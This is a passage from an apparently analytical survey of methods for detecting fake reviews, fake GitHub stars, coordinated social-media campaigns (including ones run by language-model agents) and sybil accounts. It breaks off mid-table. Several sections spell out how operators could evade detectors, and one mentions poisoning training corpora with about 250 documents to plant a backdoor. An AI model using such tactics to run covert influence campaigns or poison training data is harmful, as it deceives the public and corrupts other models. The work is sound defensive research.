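Here *a* is the number of fake accounts, *p* is the number of paying products, *g* is the score of the set the algorithm returned, and *λ* is the smallest fraction of fake reviews on any paying product. The fraud block can't score more than 2*g*, so its reviews have a total weight of at most 2*g* × (*a* + *p*). A paying product has at most *a* fake reviews and so at most *a*/*λ* reviews in total, which gives each fake review a weight of at least 1 / ln(*a*/*λ* + 5). Dividing the total weight by this minimum limits the number of fake reviews to 2*g* × (*a* + *p*) × ln(*a*/*λ* + 5). Camouflage can raise *g* only by increasing the density of a set that contains fake accounts.

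On a graph of about 90,000 TripAdvisor reviews, 50 accounts targeting between 100 and 1,000 products had to post under 2% of the possible reviews to be sure of staying within the limit, which averages less than one fake review per product. The graph was unusually favourable to the defender because its users had written barely one review each.

The theorem guarantees the score of the returned set, but not that the set is fraudulent. If an honest group, such as a fan club, is denser than the fraud block, the algorithm may return the honest group instead. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of detecting fraud in a graph depends mostly on the graph's densest normal groups.

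An operator can also lower the block's score by using more accounts. If 12 accounts had each posted one of the 12 fake reviews in the example, without camouflage, the block would have scored 0.36 and the honest group 0.62, so the algorithm would have flagged the honest reviewers. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) found that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to fraudsters who coordinate more loosely. It cites a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that used 3 million accounts to follow only 20 targets. FRAUDAR's protection therefore depends heavily on how much an extra account costs.

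Fake reviews are also harder to detect on products that already have many honest ones. If P, Q and R each had 1,000 reviews, four of them fake, the block's score would fall to 0.25. But four fakes would hardly change a product's average rating. To benefit noticeably, the seller would have to buy many more, which would make the block denser.

Hooi and colleagues tested the algorithm by adding 200 fake accounts and 200 products with paid reviews to a sample of Amazon reviews. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. F1 was above 0.95 once the fake accounts had posted at least 4% of the possible reviews of these products, or eight per account. This held whether the accounts also reviewed random products as camouflage, reviewed popular products as camouflage, or were hijacked accounts with a real history. An older method based on the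 graph's eigenvectors reached 0.9 only when there was no camouflage and the accounts had posted a larger share of the possible reviews.

They also ran it on a 2009 copy of Twitter's network, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It flagged 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between the two groups present. The researchers checked 125 accounts from each group by hand, without knowing which accounts the algorithm had flagged. They judged 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar follower counts. The flagged groups clearly contained a lot of fraud, but the researchers did not confirm it in the other 43% of followers they checked.

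### Amazon products that buy reviews

Most studies of review fraud have to guess which reviews are fake. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) avoided much of this problem by observing sellers as they bought fake reviews. The researchers found about 23 active Facebook groups, each with about 16,000 members, where sellers posted 568 requests a day on average. A reviewer would buy the product, post a five-star review and receive a refund through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. Amazon's "verified purchase" label doesn't expose these reviews, because the purchase is real.

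From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants collected a random sample of about 1,500 products from such groups. For comparison, the team took 2,714 competing products that appeared in the same Amazon search results. They linked any two products that shared a reviewer, then calculated four measures of each product's place in the network. The most useful was the clustering coefficient, which measures how often the products that share reviewers with a given product also share reviewers with each other.

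The team trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

| Evidence | AUC | Buyers caught | Competitors flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared reviewers | 0.890 | 80% | 16% |
| Metadata, such as ratings and timing | 0.874 | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.857 | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 21% |
| Everything combined | 0.932 | 83% | 12% |

Shared reviewers were the best single type of evidence, but only modestly better than wording by AUC. The gap in the share of buyers caught is much larger, partly because of where the thresholds were set, since the text classifier also raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The paper says a high catch rate is especially important for avoiding false positives, but false positives are reflected in the last column, where the network did worse than text.

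False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If sellers bought reviews for one product in ten, only about 35% of the products flagged by the network classifier would have bought reviews, compared with about 44% for the combined classifier. Sellers of some competing products may also have bought reviews without the researchers knowing, in which case the true percentages would be somewhat higher.

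He, Hollenbeck and colleagues argue that sellers can't easily remove the network evidence because they all rely on the same limited pool of paid reviewers. The economic argument is convincing, but the study didn't test sellers who tried to evade the method. The text results also come from reviews that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Network evidence probably has a larger advantage over word counts now, since a chatbot can reword a review without changing which other products the reviewer has reviewed.

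The team then grouped 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters without using labels. Two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. But the team's own classifier had identified those suspected buyers using many of the same features as the clustering, so the result is weak evidence that the method works without labels.

*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, provides better evidence. The team used only public Amazon data and recovered 92.2% of the paid reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that had appeared in the Facebook groups.

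Their method placed about one in eight verified five-star Amazon reviews up to 2023 in a structure that looked like coordinated recruitment. This figure doesn't measure the share of reviews that are fake, since honest reviews can fall within such a structure, and the 87% applies only to the most suspicious cases. Still, the study shows that an outsider can find many of the campaigns without Amazon's private data.

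### Fake stars on GitHub

Programmers publish code on GitHub in projects called repositories, and users can star a repository to show approval. A star contains no text, so it is more like a vote than a review. He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns.

Their "low activity" pattern is an account that stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never does anything else. Their other pattern is lockstep, which they looked for using CopyCatch with the 50-account, ten-target settings described above. The two patterns complement each other because a seller of stars can either discard an account after one use or keep using it. However, a group that promoted only nine repositories and used each account at least twice would still fit neither pattern by itself.

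The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about 4.9 million of them from accounts acting in lockstep. Many were on popular repositories that had probably not bought any. The researchers think fake accounts star these repositories as camouflage. They therefore kept only repositories where suspect stars made up over 10% of all stars and where, in at least one month, there were more than 50 suspect stars and they made up more than half of new stars. This left 18,617 repositories and 301,000 accounts.

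To measure recall, the team used a known campaign that had promoted malware with fake stars. The method found 688 of the campaign's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its accounts. Precision was harder to measure because nobody had labelled the stars as real or fake, so the team instead checked how many of the suspects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025.

| Group | Repositories deleted | Accounts deleted |
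| --- | --- | --- |
| Random comparison sample | 5% | 4% |
| Low activity, before the final filter | 14% | 19% |
| Low activity, after the final filter | 79% | 72% |
| Lockstep, before the final filter | 82% | 23% |
| Lockstep, after the final filter | 91% | 49% |

Low activity alone is weak evidence that an account is fraudulent, since many people try a website only once. The evidence is much stronger when dozens of low-activity accounts star the same repository in the same month. Starring in lockstep is strong evidence of fraud involving the repository even without filtering for low-activity accounts, but it is much weaker evidence about each account.

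Deletion doesn't prove the stars were fake. Many of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software or game cheats, and GitHub may have removed them for that reason. He, Kapravelos and colleagues say their evidence isn't enough to justify punishing anyone and that a platform would also need private data such as IP addresses. They note that even at 99% precision, about 180 of the repositories on their list would be false positives.

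The accounts were also becoming harder to recognise. About 15% of those in suspected campaigns had a realistic mix of activity, including publishing code, and the team couldn't always tell from a profile whether a real person ran the account. An agent built on a language model could produce such a history cheaply, but it would still have to star the customer's repository by the promised date.

### Profiles that a language model runs

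In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tested how well this kind of evidence works against machine-written profiles. They simulated attackers who add fake users to a recommendation system to promote certain products. In the most advanced attack, a language-model agent invented a persona, rated products to suit it, and wrote matching reviews. The detector, a graph neural network, scores each user by combining information from the products and reviews connected to that user. It also uses the review text and the time gaps between reviews.

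With 1% fake profiles, the full detector had an average F1 of 0.872 across five attacks and four datasets. Removing timing information reduced this to 0.821, while removing text reduced it only to 0.839. But text mattered much more against the language-model attack than against an older attack that produced only ratings. The paper concludes that text is the main signal for detecting machine-written profiles.

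Other results in the paper contradict this. MovieLens, one of the datasets, has no review text, yet the detector's F1 against the language-model attack was 0.821 there, compared with 0.816 to 0.834 on the three datasets with text. If text were the main signal, the detector should have done much worse on MovieLens.

The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. The full detector caught 89.6% of the fake profiles and flagged 4.1% of the real users. If 1% of profiles are fake, those rates imply a precision of about 18% and an F1 of about 0.30. The reported F1 of 0.872 would require about a fifth of the test profiles to be fake, and the paper doesn't mention such a test set. For each attack, the detector's average false-alarm rate was also identical to three decimal places on all four datasets, which would be an unlikely coincidence for data as different as film ratings, book reviews and restaurant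 reviews.

Even if the numbers were sound, the attacks were unrealistic. Each fake profile could rate up to 10% of the catalogue, which would be about 15,200 ratings in the books dataset, while the average real user gave about nine. The researchers also simulated the dates of the fake reviews, so the value of timing partly reflects how they chose those dates. They left tests of attackers who disguise their timing to future work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether timing or text would be more useful for detecting a real campaign run by language models.

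Neural detectors like this one also lack FRAUDAR's protection against camouflage. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) explains that they often combine information from everything an account is connected to, so links to honest products can make a fake account look more normal. Some newer detectors are designed to ignore links between accounts that seem unlike each other. In tests reported in *CAMERA* (2026), these did well on data from Reddit but poorly on data from Instagram and elsewhere, partly because fraudsters also disguise the meaning of what they write.

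An attacker can change both links and text. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make small changes to both, which reduced the performance of graph classifiers by up to 76.3%. That figure may not apply to review fraud, because they didn't test it and their attacker could delete existing links as well as add new ones.

Benchmarks are slow to reflect these threats. *Let Relations Speak* (Zuo, He and colleagues, 2026) still evaluated a new fraud detector on Amazon reviews released in 2013 and Yelp reviews released in 2015, years before language models could write convincing fakes.

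### A system in daily use

The most relevant recent evidence comes from *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that the Chinese retailer JD.com runs across its whole platform. The platform receives more than 1.5 million new reviews a day. The system investigates when review statistics look abnormal or when a staff member asks it to. It finds the 25 most similar reviews from the previous 30 days, comparing meaning, exact words and images. It then looks up the accounts, devices, IP addresses and products connected to those reviews, and adds other reviews from the same sources posted at around the same time. A language model then examines the evidence and gives a verdict with reasons.

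The team compared the system with several others on reviews from 15 product categories at JD.com.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JARVIS | 98.8% | 90.1% | 0.942 |
| JD.com's previous system | 95.3% | 83.0% | 0.887 |
| The shared-reviewer method from the Amazon study | 80.3% | 81.5% | 0.809 |
| FraudSquad | 68.6% | 60.1% | 0.641 |

FraudSquad, a 2025 detector by Liu and colleagues, is designed mainly to catch reviews written by language models. It scored low on a test of deceptive reviews in general, and the paper doesn't say how many of those were machine-written, so the score doesn't show that FraudSquad fails at its main task. The paper also doesn't explain how the team labelled the reviews or what share were fake, so the 98.8% precision may not hold on the live site. In a live trial, JARVIS found 27% more deceptive reviews than the previous system, and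 human checkers confirmed a slightly higher share of its findings.

Accuracy fell more when the researchers removed the accounts, devices, IP addresses and products from the evidence than when they removed the similar reviews. Because the reviews came from a real platform, this is better evidence than the TH-GNN experiment provided that links between accounts matter more than text. But much of the advantage may come from devices and IP addresses, which only the platform can see. A chatbot company has similar records for the people who rate its answers, but a pretraining team has none for the people who write web pages.

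## Finding coordinated campaigns whose messages never repeat

Paid reviewers must all post about the products they were hired to review, but the accounts in a political campaign on a social network don't have to post on any common page. Researchers therefore look for other things the accounts have in common, such as links, hashtags, wording or timing. An operator can use a language model to vary most of these with almost no effort.

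### Linking accounts that act alike

Most detectors follow a method that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. The analyst picks one kind of behaviour, such as posting links, and draws a network that joins each account to the links it posted. The analyst then builds a coordination network, which joins accounts that posted the same links and gives stronger ties to those that share more of them. Dropping the weak ties leaves clusters of accounts that act unusually alike. The same steps work for hashtags, reposts or replies. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes one application, in which researchers looked for groups attacking the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. They joined accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance.

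Widely shared links need less weight, just as reviews of best-sellers do. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, therefore start from a formula first used for scientists who write papers together:

tie strength = sum over shared items of 1 / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of accounts that used the item. If only two accounts post a link, it adds 1 to the tie between them, but if 1,001 accounts post it, it adds only 0.001 to the tie between each pair. The team also gives two actions more weight when they are closer together in time. Most earlier methods use a fixed time window, such as six hours, which works well only if the analyst already knows how fast the campaign moves.

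They also keep a separate network for each kind of behaviour. If an analyst merges these networks, fake accounts can like or follow at random to link themselves to many unrelated accounts, which makes the coordinated group harder to identify.

### Campaigns planted in real Telegram data

Researchers can rarely test detectors of such campaigns, because platforms seldom reveal which accounts belonged to one. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) addressed this by writing their own campaigns and inserting them into a saved copy of real data from Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. They posted nothing on Telegram. The real data contain 1.07 million messages sent between March and August 2025 by 195 public channels, chosen for their coverage of the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

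Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Every fake channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary news posts a day, written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model. It also pushed a fictional claim, usually four times a day. Some claims named invented organisations. Others were vague, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open, and contained no rare names for the detectors to match. The channels either copied the same text, reworded it, wrote half of the versions in Russian, or restated the claim in the styles they imitated. They posted within five minutes of each other or spread their posts over six hours.

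The researchers tested five detectors. Three look for identical text within an hour, the same link within an hour, or a habit of posting in the same two-minute slots. The other two look for similar wording or similar meaning within six hours. The meaning detector uses embeddings that place English and Russian sentences in the same space, so it can match a post with its translation. When a detector compares posts, it calculates the tie between two channels as

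tie = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Dividing by volume is essential, because large news channels covering the same events publish many similar posts, and in early tests without the division they outranked the campaign.

The table shows the AUC for campaigns of ten channels, averaged over three versions of each.

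| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Same timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
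| Reworded, spread out, vague claims | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, one claim a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Own voices, spread out, vague claims, one a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Each of the first three detectors worked only while the campaign kept showing the pattern it was built to detect, and performed at about chance otherwise. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that a language model makes rewording effortless, and that staggering posts and dropping links are just as easy. Dropping links is a drawback for an operator who wants website visitors, but an operator who only wants a claim to enter a training corpus doesn't need them.

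A campaign can change its wording much more easily than it can drop its claim. The detector based on meaning found every campaign that posted four times a day, in both languages and at every size. At a threshold that caught 80% of the fake channels, it flagged at most 0.3% of the honest ones.

The test probably overstates this detector's performance, for two reasons. First, the slowest campaigns spread each round of posts over six hours, the same window the detector searched, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle a round spread over several days. A wider window would catch those posts but would also match more honest ones. Second, the fake channels' ordinary posts all came from one model reacting to the same headlines, which may have made the channels more alike than a real campaign's would be. The researchers acknowledge this second weakness.

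### What changes when a campaign slows down

With one claim a day, the AUC for similar meaning was still 0.94 when the campaign reworded its posts and 0.87 when each channel used its own voice. But the ten most suspicious channels included only one fake on average in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Even at an AUC of 0.94, about 6% of honest channels outrank a typical fake one. With 195 honest channels, that is about 12, enough to fill the top ten.

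The scoring formula largely explains the drop. At four claims a day, 4 of a fake channel's 14 daily posts push the claim. If each of these matches one post on every other fake channel, each tie is 4/14, or 0.29, and the channel scores 1.43. At one claim a day, each tie is 1/11 and the score is 0.45. Real channels measured in a calm week with no campaign had a median score of 0.14, and a tenth scored above 0.44. A slow campaign's channels therefore score about the same as the real channels that most resemble each other.

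To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest case, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the honest ones. That is about 32 honest channels for every 8 fakes, a precision of 20%. Fakes were also unusually common in this dataset. The rate of false alarms varied by type of channel. The detector flagged 30% of channels that offer alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones.

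The detector doesn't take politics into account, but it flags channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same state media, and such channels are more common on some sides than on others. A different detector can have the opposite bias. During the June 2025 war, the detector for similar wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. These percentages are rough because there were only eight Israeli channels. Still, a platform that acted on such flags automatically would silence some political communities far more than others.

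Posting less often also limits what a campaign can achieve, though perhaps not enough to matter for training data. Ten channels that each post one claim a day produce 250 items in 25 days, which is as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed for their simple backdoor. Changing what a model says about a well-covered subject probably takes many more documents.

### When the honest background is also machine-written

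Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a second set of tests in a simulation where the same language model imitated 100 of the real channels. The simulated channels read each other's posts and a replay of real messages from 20 official and state-run channels. Every detector failed in this simulation. The meaning detector's AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.61, and catching 80% of the fake channels meant flagging more than half of the honest ones.

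The main reason is that the simulated honest channels were so alike. Their median score was 6.1, about 40 times the figure for real channels and far above the 1.43 that a loud campaign would reach in the example. Honest channels on real platforms could also become more alike as more people write with language models. But 100 channels run by one model on similar news are an extreme case, and the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be with many models and human editors.

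A second cause, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it, is that the fake channels in the simulation published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten. Only 4 in roughly 50 posts then pushed the claim, which by the same arithmetic gives a score of about 0.40, lower than that of the slow campaign. A loud campaign might therefore escape detection on the real Telegram too by adding ordinary posts, though the researchers did not test this against real channels. Dividing by volume protects large news channels, but it also protects a fake channel that posts a lot. FRAUDAR avoids this problem because its weights ignore how active an account is.

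The researchers also let some simulated honest channels follow the fake ones. In each of two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 honest channels restated its claims in their own posts, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of those 15. People persuaded by a campaign look much like its members, so content alone can't separate the two groups. They suggest using an account's age, its position in the network over time, and who influenced whom.

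The simulated campaigns were simpler than real ones in some ways. The fake channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use old accounts. Real operators could also combine tactics or adapt after being caught. The data cover one region's conflicts in two languages, and a single model wrote all the campaigns.

### How strong a signal has to be

A better detector might have found the slow campaigns, or they might have been too faint for any detector. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) calculates when coordination becomes too faint to detect from a different signal, the timing of actions.

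They compare two accounts that acted on the same items, for example by reposting the same posts, and measure the average gap between their actions. They then redraw the times at random 100 times, following a null model, which is a description of how independent accounts behave. The share of random versions with gaps at least as short gives a p-value, the chance that independent accounts would look this synchronised. After combining the p-values from all the items the two accounts share, they calculate a score for the pair:

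Y = −ln p − 1

For independent accounts, this score averages 0 and has a variance of 1. A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 3.6. The signal strength, μ, is the average score among pairs of accounts in the campaign.

The pair scores for n accounts form a table with a row and a column for each account. A campaign of k accounts raises the scores where its own rows and columns cross, but the analyst doesn't know which rows those are. One way to look for a campaign is to add up all the scores. With 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, and chance alone typically moves their total by about 7,070. A campaign of 100 accounts has 4,950 pairs, so it needs a signal of 1.43 to move the total by as much. The spectral method looks for the strongest single pattern in the table, measured by the table's largest eigenvalue. It needs a signal above √n / (k − 1), which is 1.01 here.

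The lower of these two requirements is the boundary of the "easy" regime:

easy above: the smaller of √n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

A second boundary marks where detection becomes "impossible":

impossible below: the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n / k²

Detection is "impossible" when, for any test, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the campaign add up to at least 0.34. Between the two boundaries, detection is "hard". Searching every possible group might succeed there, but the number of possible groups of 100 among 10,000 accounts has 242 digits.

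| Campaign accounts among 10,000 | Impossible below | Easy above | Easy above, with four independent signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

A signal of 1.01 corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.13 for each pair, which would not look suspicious for two accounts on their own. A group of 100 can still be easy to detect because it has so many pairs. In a group of 20, the typical pair would need a p-value of about 0.002 for the group to be as easy to detect. An operator with 100 accounts can therefore make them much harder to detect by splitting them into five groups of 20 that never act on the same items, but then only 20 accounts can promote any one post.

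The upper boundary is less firm for small groups. When k is below √n (100 here), Iannucci and colleagues show only that the two methods above fail in the hard regime, so a better fast method may exist. For larger groups, a widely believed conjecture in computer science implies that no fast method can do much better. Both boundaries concern only whether a campaign is present. Identifying which accounts belong to it is at least as difficult.

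Combining scores from different kinds of behaviour makes campaigns easier to detect. If a campaign leaves equally strong and independent signals in M kinds of behaviour, adding the scores multiplies the signal by M but the noise by only √M, so every detection boundary falls by a factor of √M. Four such signals halve the boundaries, so the combined score can reveal a campaign that is undetectable in each kind of behaviour alone.

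### Why a dense cluster is not proof

Iannucci and colleagues compared the theory with 26 information operations that a major social media platform had identified and taken down. The dataset also includes control accounts for each operation. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that these accounts used the same hashtags at the same times but had no known link to the operation. Iannucci's team looked at seven kinds of behaviour, such as using a hashtag or reposting a post, which gave 199 networks. The table shows the spectral method's results under one of the team's null models, excluding one network with no measurable signal.

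| Predicted regime | Networks | Test found a significant cluster | Accounts found matched the operation better than chance | Median F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 26 | 25 | 12 | 0.02 |
| Easy | 162 | 156 | 134 | 0.66 |

The theory predicted well where the method would succeed. The first row matters most to anyone using such tools, because all ten networks contained a statistically significant cluster, yet the method found the operation in none of them. Some groups of ordinary users act more alike than the accounts in a real campaign. When the team combined all seven kinds of behaviour, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts the method picked out belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. The pairs it picked out had scores 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as the operation's own.

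Many published methods will return a group whether or not there is a campaign. For example, Di Marco and colleagues use data on the 2019 British election in which accounts count as "coordinated" if they are linked by similarity scores in the top 1%. Because every dataset has a top 1%, this rule always finds some. They call this coordinated behaviour but don't claim that the accounts were fake. They also found that these accounts had little influence on how posts spread, while some state-backed operations had a lot, so detecting coordination doesn't show that it worked.

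Combining the networks also helped less than the theory predicts. The calculation assumes that every pair of accounts can be compared on all seven kinds of behaviour, but a typical pair could be compared on only 1.34 of them. Members of an operation also specialised in different behaviours, so combining the networks diluted the strongest signal with weaker ones.

The share of networks in the easy regime was 81% under one null model and 36% under another. The first assumes that independent accounts act at random times throughout the period when they are active. The second accounts for surges in activity, such as when a video goes viral. If two accounts both repost a video within an hour of its release, the match looks suspicious under the first model, but ordinary under the second if thousands of people reposted the video in that hour.

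The null model that allows for viral posts produces few false alarms among ordinary users but can also miss a campaign. If only two accounts in the data reposted something, their own behaviour defines what counts as normal for that post, so they can't look suspicious. The cruder model can still pick up the campaign, but it raises ordinary users' scores too, because people who are awake at the same hours look coordinated. None of the four null models the team tried allows for both daily habits and viral posts.

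The cruder models recovered the operations best. Using reposts of the same post, the spectral method reached a median F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 20 methods the team had compared earlier. These scores aren't quite comparable because the spectral method was told how many accounts to look for, which a real investigator wouldn't know.

This success is also a reason to distrust the benchmark. If crude timing is enough to separate the fake accounts from real users, the operators were not trying to hide their timing. The platform may have caught these operations because they were careless, in which case better-hidden ones are missing from the data. Researchers also sampled the control accounts with at most 100 posts on each relevant date, which may make those accounts' timing look different. Accuracy on known operations therefore probably overstates accuracy against an attacker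 who adapts.

### Campaigns that AI agents run

Language models can also run the accounts, deciding what to post and whom to support. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but nobody told them how to coordinate. In one version they knew only their goal, and in another they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they discussed tactics and voted on them every five rounds.

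| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Discussion and votes | Ordinary agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of possible links within the team | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Similarity of the agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as much as agents that voted, but sharing only a goal produced most of the difference from ordinary agents. This helps defenders a little, because an operator can't avoid a coordination signal just by stopping the agents from communicating. But the operator could tell them to avoid each other's posts and vary their arguments, and Orlando and colleagues did not test agents that were trying to hide. A network of 50 agents is also so small that teammates keep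 encountering each other.

Coordinated LLM agents can shift opinion in a simulated group while each message looks ordinary. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), adding 80 agents with opposing views raised the share of users against capitalism by 33.2% and the share against abortion by 12.5%. Simulated users may be easier to sway than people.

The best real-world evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. AI-text detectors are useless there because the honest participants are also language models. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts had written 32.4% of about 406,000 comments. Their comments were more varied than a typical account's, so a search for repeated text would have missed them. Their timing was a clearer sign of coordination. On the 877 posts where more than one of the four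 commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and almost all of their dated comments came on a single day.

Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts, which is likely but not certain. A gap of 12 seconds is weaker evidence on Moltbook than it would be among people, because the median time to a post's first comment there was 16 seconds, according to *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026). The repetition across hundreds of posts and the shared burst of activity are more convincing than the gap. Li also reports that before the accounts stopped, they switched to posting in batches a fraction of a second apart. Gaps that short are, if anything, easier to detect, but an operator could just as easily have added random delays.

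Zhang and colleagues looked for coordination across the whole site in its first days and found at least one sign of it in 3,734 of about 27,000 agents, or 13.7%. In one obvious case, 136 accounts posted an identical command to create a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times in total. In another, 141 accounts had the same name followed by different numbers. But the 13.7% also includes 1,183 agents that replied to their own posts, which an agent can do alone. Without them, the share could be as low as 9.4%. Only 20 agents showed three or more signs. The count could also be too low, because the researchers looked for duplicate text, matching names and shared timing, all of which a careful operator can avoid.

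People were behind much of this activity. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, and can configure it to spread spam. Li estimated human involvement from the timing of posts. Agents wake up on a fixed schedule, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. By this measure, 54.8% of the agents with enough posts to classify showed signs of human prompting, and 15.3% appeared to run on their own. An agent that runs on schedule can still be part of a campaign, because its owner may have written the campaign into its files.

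The number of agents was also a very poor guide to the number of people. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. By October, only about 185,000 agents had ever posted or commented. When the site opened, one person could register hundreds of agents, and nothing limited how fast they posted.

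## Limiting what one person can do with many identities

If a platform, unlike Moltbook, could make extra identities hard to get or give them no extra influence, convincing writing and varied timing would help fake accounts much less. But the platform would need some way to tell people apart.

### Why strangers can't prove they are separate

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave the problem its name, examines how a computer on an open network can tell whether two strangers are really two parties. Without an authority that both sides trust, the computer can only set a task that one party couldn't complete twice at once, such as solving a puzzle, storing a lot of data or answering within a short time.

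The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ identities. If a cheap phone can solve the puzzle in the time allowed, a server that is 1,000 times as fast can pass as 1,000 phones. All identities must also do the task at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another, each under a new identity, with no limit on the number of identities.

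Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker who gets q fake identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 10,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, that gives the attacker 1,000 identities.

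Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can exclude sybils only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all members test all identities simultaneously, and each identity needs more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

A review site or chatbot company has a central operator, so the argument doesn't rule out a defence there. But an operator who knows only a user's email address knows little more than Douceur's computer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that trusted certification could in principle eliminate sybils, but that Douceur gives no method for limiting each person to one certificate. The later proposals each rely on something that is supposed to be hard to get in bulk, such as friends, a record of good judgement, money or a legal identity.

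### Trust that spreads through friendships

An operator can create a million accounts and link them all to each other, but linking them to honest people requires those people's consent. A link between an honest identity and a fake one (a sybil) is called an attack edge. If attack edges are rare, only a few links connect the sybils to honest identities, and an algorithm can look for that bottleneck.

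SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, described in 2012, starts by giving a fixed amount of trust to a few accounts that staff have checked by hand. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them:

new trust of v = sum over v's friends u of (trust of u / number of u's links)

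After about log n steps, where n is the number of accounts, the algorithm stops and divides each account's trust by its number of links. The accounts with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The paper's example has five honest accounts, A to E, and four sybils, F to I. The honest links are A–B, A–C, B–C, B–E, C–D and D–E, and the sybil links are F–G, F–I, G–H, G–I and H–I. The only attack edge is E–F. Staff have checked C and D, which start with 324 units of trust each. In the first step, C sends 108 units to each of its three friends and D sends 162 to each of its two. Trust first reaches a sybil in the second step, when E passes 54 units to F.

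| Account | Links | Trust after four steps | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, honest | 2 | 92 | 46.0 |
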